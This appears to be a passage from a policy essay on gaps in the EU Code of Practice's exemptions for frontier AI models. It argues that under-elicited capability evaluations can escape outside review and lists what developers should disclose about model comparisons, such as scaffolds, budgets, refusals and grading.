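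The developer of a model that counts as similarly safe doesn't have to get an independent outside evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the status covers every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. A company that under-elicits its new model could therefore avoid the outside tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

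The AI Office still receives the company's justification, a description of how it elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are likely to reveal only very common faults. If a technical problem spoiled 20% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 67%, but if it spoiled 5%, the chance would be 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should when a model only narrowly qualifies.

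The Code also exempts a company from its security rules for any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. This is sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the clause doesn't specify the benchmarks, the margin, the elicitation, or whether the model has to be inferior in every domain. Muse Spark passed more chemical tasks than open model A but fewer biological ones, so whether it qualifies as inferior could depend on which tasks the company counts. A thief could also fine-tune the stolen model, so the company should compare fine-tuned versions of both models.

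### What a developer should disclose

Readers need the following information about every model in a comparison, including the existing models used for comparison. If some details would help an attacker, the developer can give them to a regulator or an outside reviewer and publish the rest.

- Versions and dates of the models, benchmarks and safety framework. These reveal an outdated comparator or a different list of tasks, such as the 10 and 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench.
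- The scaffold, and who ran it. This reveals scores copied from another company's setup.
- Tools and internet access, including blocked pages. These reveal whether one model could look up the answers or had a browser that the other lacked.
- Budgets for tokens, time and money, with the share of runs that reached a limit. A large share suggests that the score was still rising when the tester stopped.
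- Attempts, meaning the number of runs, the submissions allowed in each, and any feedback between them. These reveal a best-of-many score compared with a single try.
- Fine-tuning for each model, including "none", with scores before and after. A large gain for one model suggests that the others may have unused ability too.
- Staff effort on each model, and how much the last round of work added. This reveals a comparator that nobody tried hard to improve, or a new model that was still getting better.
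- Refusals for each model, and how the tester counted them. These reveal unwillingness recorded as inability, or percentages based on different tasks.
- Grading, including the marking scheme and the identity of any model used as a marker. This reveals a model that marked its own answers, or partial credit compared with full completion.
- Failed runs, with their causes and whether the tester repeated, excluded or counted them. These reveal technical faults recorded as a lack of ability.
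- The expected direction of each remaining difference, and whether it works for or against the conclusion. This reveals a claim of low risk that depends on a bias in its favour.
- The result that would have changed the decision, set before testing. For Muse Spark, Meta could have said in advance how many completed attack scenarios would raise its cyber rating. If no possible score would have changed the decision, the comparison was not a reason for it.
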